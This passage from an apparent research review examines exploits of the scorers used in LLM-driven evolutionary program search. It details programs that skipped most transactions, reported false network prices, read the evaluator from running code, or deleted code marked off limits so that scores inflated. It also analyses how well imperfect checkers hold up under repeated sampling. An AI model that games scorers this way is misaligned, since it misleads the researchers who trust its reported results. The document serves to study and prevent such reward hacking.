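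The audit was mainly about token use. One step of archive search used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, because the prompt includes stored programs, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. With the same number of tokens, archive search beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it won by 23–28%. That problem is to place points in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle.

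Those figures leave out programs that won by exploiting the scorer. The table shows what each scorer accepted and how many runs such a program won. The last column shows how removing these programs changed the ratio of archive search's best score to independent sampling's.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs won this way | Effect of removing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Scheduling 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 | 5.06 to 1.02 (AdaEvolve) |
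| Cloudcast | Sending no data | 2 of 113 | Under 0.1% |
| Cloudcast | Reporting a false price | 2 of 113 | 1.08 to 1.05 (EvoX) |
| PRISM | Serving 2% of requests | 22 of 120 | None (already excluded) |
| Circle packing | No exploit found | 0 of 120 | None |
| Heilbronn | No exploit found | 0 of 120 | None |

Seven of the 120 Cloudcast winners could not be rerun, leaving 113. The circle packing and Heilbronn scorers check the program's output themselves.

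Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, a companion paper, explain how the scheduling exploit worked. The task is to order three workloads of 100 transactions each so that they finish quickly:

score = 1,000,000 / (1 + total time)

The best EvoX program scheduled all 300 transactions in 227 time units, so it scored 1,000,000/228, or 4,386. The best AdaEvolve program scheduled one transaction from each workload and skipped the other 297. It finished in 46 units and scored 1,000,000/47, or 21,277. The scorer checked that a schedule was a valid ordering of the transactions it contained, but not whether any were missing.

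The false prices in Cloudcast were harder to detect. In this task, a program plans how to send data between cloud regions cheaply. The simulator calculated the cost from the network data the program submitted, not from the real network, so a program could deliver all the data at a fraction of the true price. Rerunning the program gives the same false price, so Oved and colleagues could catch it only by comparing the submitted network with the real one.

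*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports another weakness in Cloudcast. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote a program that searched the running code for the evaluator and used the evaluator to test its own plans. Genuine programs scored at most about 0.010 and the exploits typically scored above 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. This filter would miss an exploit that scored lower and reject a genuine program that scored higher.

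### Differences between methods and models

The scheduling exploit affected the three methods differently. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs produced the program that skipped 297 transactions. OpenEvolve's best program dropped only about 45 transactions from one workload and scored 4,973. Removing exploits lowered OpenEvolve's ratio from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX's ratio stayed at 1.04 because all 40 of its winners scheduled every transaction.

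With so few bad runs, this difference could easily be luck. If three bad runs were distributed at random among the 120 runs, any given method would have none of them about 29% of the time.

Two exploits were enough to change the ranking of the methods. Single runs averaged 4,766 for AdaEvolve, 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. If both AdaEvolve exploits scored 21,277, its other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, so without the exploits it would have come last instead of first.

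A researcher who picked one of those 40 AdaEvolve runs at random would have had a 5% chance of seeing the extreme exploit, and one who picked three would have had a 15% chance. Oved and colleagues argue that this is a reason to do many runs, since they expose flaws in the scorer. But many runs also make it more likely that someone who takes the top-scoring program will end up with an exploit.

The researchers repeated the three systems tasks with another model, gemini-2.5-flash. All 118 of the scheduling winners they checked placed every transaction, but three Cloudcast winners reported false prices. If the two models were equally prone to the scheduling exploit, all three bad scheduling runs would come from gpt-5-mini about one time in eight, so the result is only weak evidence that the exploit depends on the model.

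### What the audit can and can't attribute to diversity

The audit's counts of winning exploits put a minimum on discovery chance, because a run can contain an exploit that doesn't win. On PRISM, that minimum is 22 in 120, or 18%. Oved and colleagues report exploit share only for the worst scheduling run. Severity was extreme in that task. If a schedule missing 297 of its 300 transactions is worth nothing, the gap is the full 21,277. Exploit variety was low, since every winning exploit in the table either left work undone or misreported its price.

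None of this shows whether diversity caused the exploits. All three methods keep an archive, but they differ in how they choose parents, what they put in the prompt and the resources each step uses. A test of diversity would keep all of that the same and change only how strongly the method rewards or preserves diversity.

The audit gives stronger evidence about the effect of the scorer. The same methods, model and number of steps produced 22 winning exploits on PRISM and none on the two tasks whose scorers check their output. Archive search had its largest lead over independent sampling on Heilbronn, one of those two tasks, so a varied search can reach much higher scores without exploiting the scorer.

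The tasks differ in other ways, but circle packing can also be exploited. Ishibashi and colleagues used the same problem, fitting 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Their system, Vesper, uses a coding agent that can read files, run tests and fix its own errors before it submits a program. When they ran it without a filter for exploits, one program scored more than 10 billion, while the best known packings score about 2.636.

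With the filter on, a second model flagged 7.8% of programs in one setting and 16.6% in another. The filter flagged none of the programs a smaller model wrote. These rates include any mistakes by the flagging model.

Vesper maintains diversity through islands alone, without a MAP-Elites archive. OpenEvolve, which has both, never scored above 2.55 on the same task, so it produced no comparable exploit. The comparison shows that a system with fewer mechanisms for maintaining diversity can produce the more severe exploit. It doesn't show that an archive prevents exploits, because Vesper's agents could also do far more than OpenEvolve could.

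### Did independent sampling find the same exploits?

Oved and colleagues don't report how many exploits the independent samples contained, but we can partly infer this from their ratios. AdaEvolve's exploit scored 21,277, or 5.06 times the best independent sample's score, so that sample scored about 4,200. None of the scheduling samples therefore used the extreme exploit. Some may still have dropped a few transactions and scheduled the rest badly, which could give an ordinary score.

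The absence of the extreme exploit from the 8,000 independent samples is weak evidence about whether archives help find it. Archive search found it in two of 120 runs, or at least twice in 24,000 programs. If each independent sample had the same chance of containing it, a set of 8,000 would lack it about half the time. Even at AdaEvolve's higher rate of two in 8,000, the set would lack it about 14% of the time.

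Independent sampling and archive search differ more clearly after an exploit is found. Independent sampling has no memory, so an exploit in one sample doesn't affect the next, whereas in archive search the exploit can become a parent of later candidates. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery by AI, describes how invalid results that pass the check and enter the archive can change what the system generates next, so that it keeps reproducing the error. This feedback can explain how one exploit accounted for over a third of the candidates in the worst scheduling run.

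The feedback increases the share of exploits, but it increases their severity only if later edits improve their scores. In Vesper's unfiltered runs, the search still found good valid programs despite the exploits. The best valid packing scored 2.63599, at least as high as the best in the filtered runs.

### Repeated sampling with an imperfect checker

Independent sampling can also produce wrong programs that pass the tests. In 2024, some researchers hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by writing programs repeatedly until one passed its tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed why this can fail in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 write at least 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They used the original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to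 determine which programs were correct.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. More attempts can't fix this, because another passing program from the same model is no more likely to be correct than the last. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's passing programs, the weak model can't match that accuracy, however many attempts it makes.

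Those models are now long out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that draws N samples and submits one of the accepted ones at random:

chance of submitting a right answer = (a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

Here a is the chance that a single sample is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all. As N grows, the result approaches a/s, the share of accepted answers that are right.

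Suppose the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The table compares a model that is right 30% of the time with one that is right 5% of the time.

| Samples | Stronger model: right | Stronger model: wrong | Weaker model: right | Weaker model: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 7% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 69% | 18% | 17% | 36% |
| 20 | 79% | 21% | 31% | 65% |
| No limit | 79% | 21% | 32% | 68% |

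In the remaining cases, the checker accepts nothing and the system submits no answer. For the weaker model, more attempts add about twice as many wrong submissions as right ones. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts is zero.

Real problems also vary in difficulty. Easy ones tend to get a passing program within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. This is why Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below 10 when wrong programs were penalized, even if extra attempts were not.

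*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern in maths problems. Human experts marked answers that had passed an automatic check, and more of the answers were wrong on problems that had needed more attempts. If a check accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones, about 2% of accepted answers are wrong when the model is right half the time, and about 66% are wrong when it is right 1% of the time.

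A stronger model doesn't remove the problem. Iyengar found that wrong answers from more capable models were more likely to pass. This is compatible with the earlier finding because a stronger model also gives fewer wrong answers. For example, suppose all right answers pass. If a strong model is right 80% of the time and 20% of its wrong answers pass, about 5% of its accepted answers are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 10% of its wrong answers pass, about 47% of its accepted answers are wrong.

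Adding more checkers may not help either, because they can miss the same errors. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of maths problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Mixing in answers from a second model raises the chance that at least one answer is right, but this helps less if both models fail on the same problems.

A pass-or-fail checker gives every accepted answer the same chance of being chosen, but program search usually chooses the program with the highest score. In transaction scheduling, all the programs with the top score of 21,277 were exploits, so a search that found one would always choose it. This can happen even when the search doesn't reward diversity.

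### Full rewrites and small edits

Program-search systems also differ in how much of a program the model may change at once. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried three of them on ten problems in computer systems. They observed that letting the model rewrite the whole file made exploits much more frequent and more subtle than limiting it to small edits. They don't give counts, so the size of the difference is unknown.

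In one example, from PRISM, a rewrite deleted the variable that set the GPU memory limit. This caused an error each time the program used the limit, but the program caught the error and continued as if there were no limit. In Cloudcast, the model's task was only to improve the function that finds routes, but it had access to the whole file. It wrote a program that left out some of the data, which cut the cost by 90%.

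Cheng and colleagues describe edit size as a way to regulate diversity. They recommend starting with small edits and moving to full rewrites when the search needs more varied programs. If edit size does regulate diversity, their observation would support the claim that diversity makes exploits worse.

But step size, the distance between a new program and its parent, is different from diversity, which is how much the candidates differ from one another. A convergent search can make huge changes and keep only the best result, and MAP-Elites can fill a whole map through tiny changes. Larger steps do make new candidates more varied before selection, and they can carry a search past a dead end.

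Full rewrites also give the model access to code it should leave alone, and both examples depend on that access. To separate the two effects, a researcher could let the model rewrite its own function completely but restore the rest of the file before each test. Jin and colleagues do something similar in a search for faster ways to train a language model. The model may edit any part of the program, but their system afterwards restores the original training data, test data and formula for measuring errors. This also blocks legitimate improvements to the formula.

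### Two exploits from one small edit

The opposite case, a tiny edit that causes a severe exploit, occurred in a search for ways to save memory. When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key–value cache. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for rules for choosing which tokens to keep. They scored each rule by the model's accuracy on questions about long texts after the rule had discarded most of the cache.

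The rule moved the k most important tokens to the end of a list and then returned only the last k. In two runs, the language model that edited the code deleted the five characters that limited the output to the last k. The new rules returned the whole list, discarding nothing, and the evaluator never checked how many tokens a rule kept. In a test where a rule was supposed to discard 88% of the cache, both scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for the full cache.

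When the researchers put the five characters back, one rule scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. If we treat these repaired scores as the goal values, the gaps were 27.4 and 68.6, even though the two rules had looked equally good.

The second exploit came from a longer run of 1,500 steps. The researchers had marked the token-returning code as off limits. By step 1,073 the search had found a legitimate rule that scored 90.7, within about half a point of the researchers' best. At step 1,264 it found a program with the same five characters missing from the off-limits code. That program scored 95.6, and the search discarded the legitimate rule.

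OpenEvolve's default prompt didn't mention the markers, and the software didn't enforce them. Small edits therefore protect the rest of a program only if the system rejects edits outside the permitted part.

This study also comes closest to varying diversity while keeping the proxy the same. One 500-step run with three islands and a population of 200 produced no exploit. To see whether extra diversity would lead to a different family of rules, Poudel and colleagues then tried four runs with 9 to 12 islands and populations of 400 to 600. Three of these runs also had more randomness in the model's output. None led to a different family of rules, but two produced the missing-characters exploit.

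Two of the four more diverse runs had an exploit, and the single less diverse run had none. If the two exploits had fallen at random among the five runs, the less diverse run would still have had none 60% of the time. The more random runs weren't consistently worse either, since the most random one had no exploit. The researchers have since made the evaluator reject any rule that keeps the wrong number of tokens, which blocks this exploit at every diversity setting.
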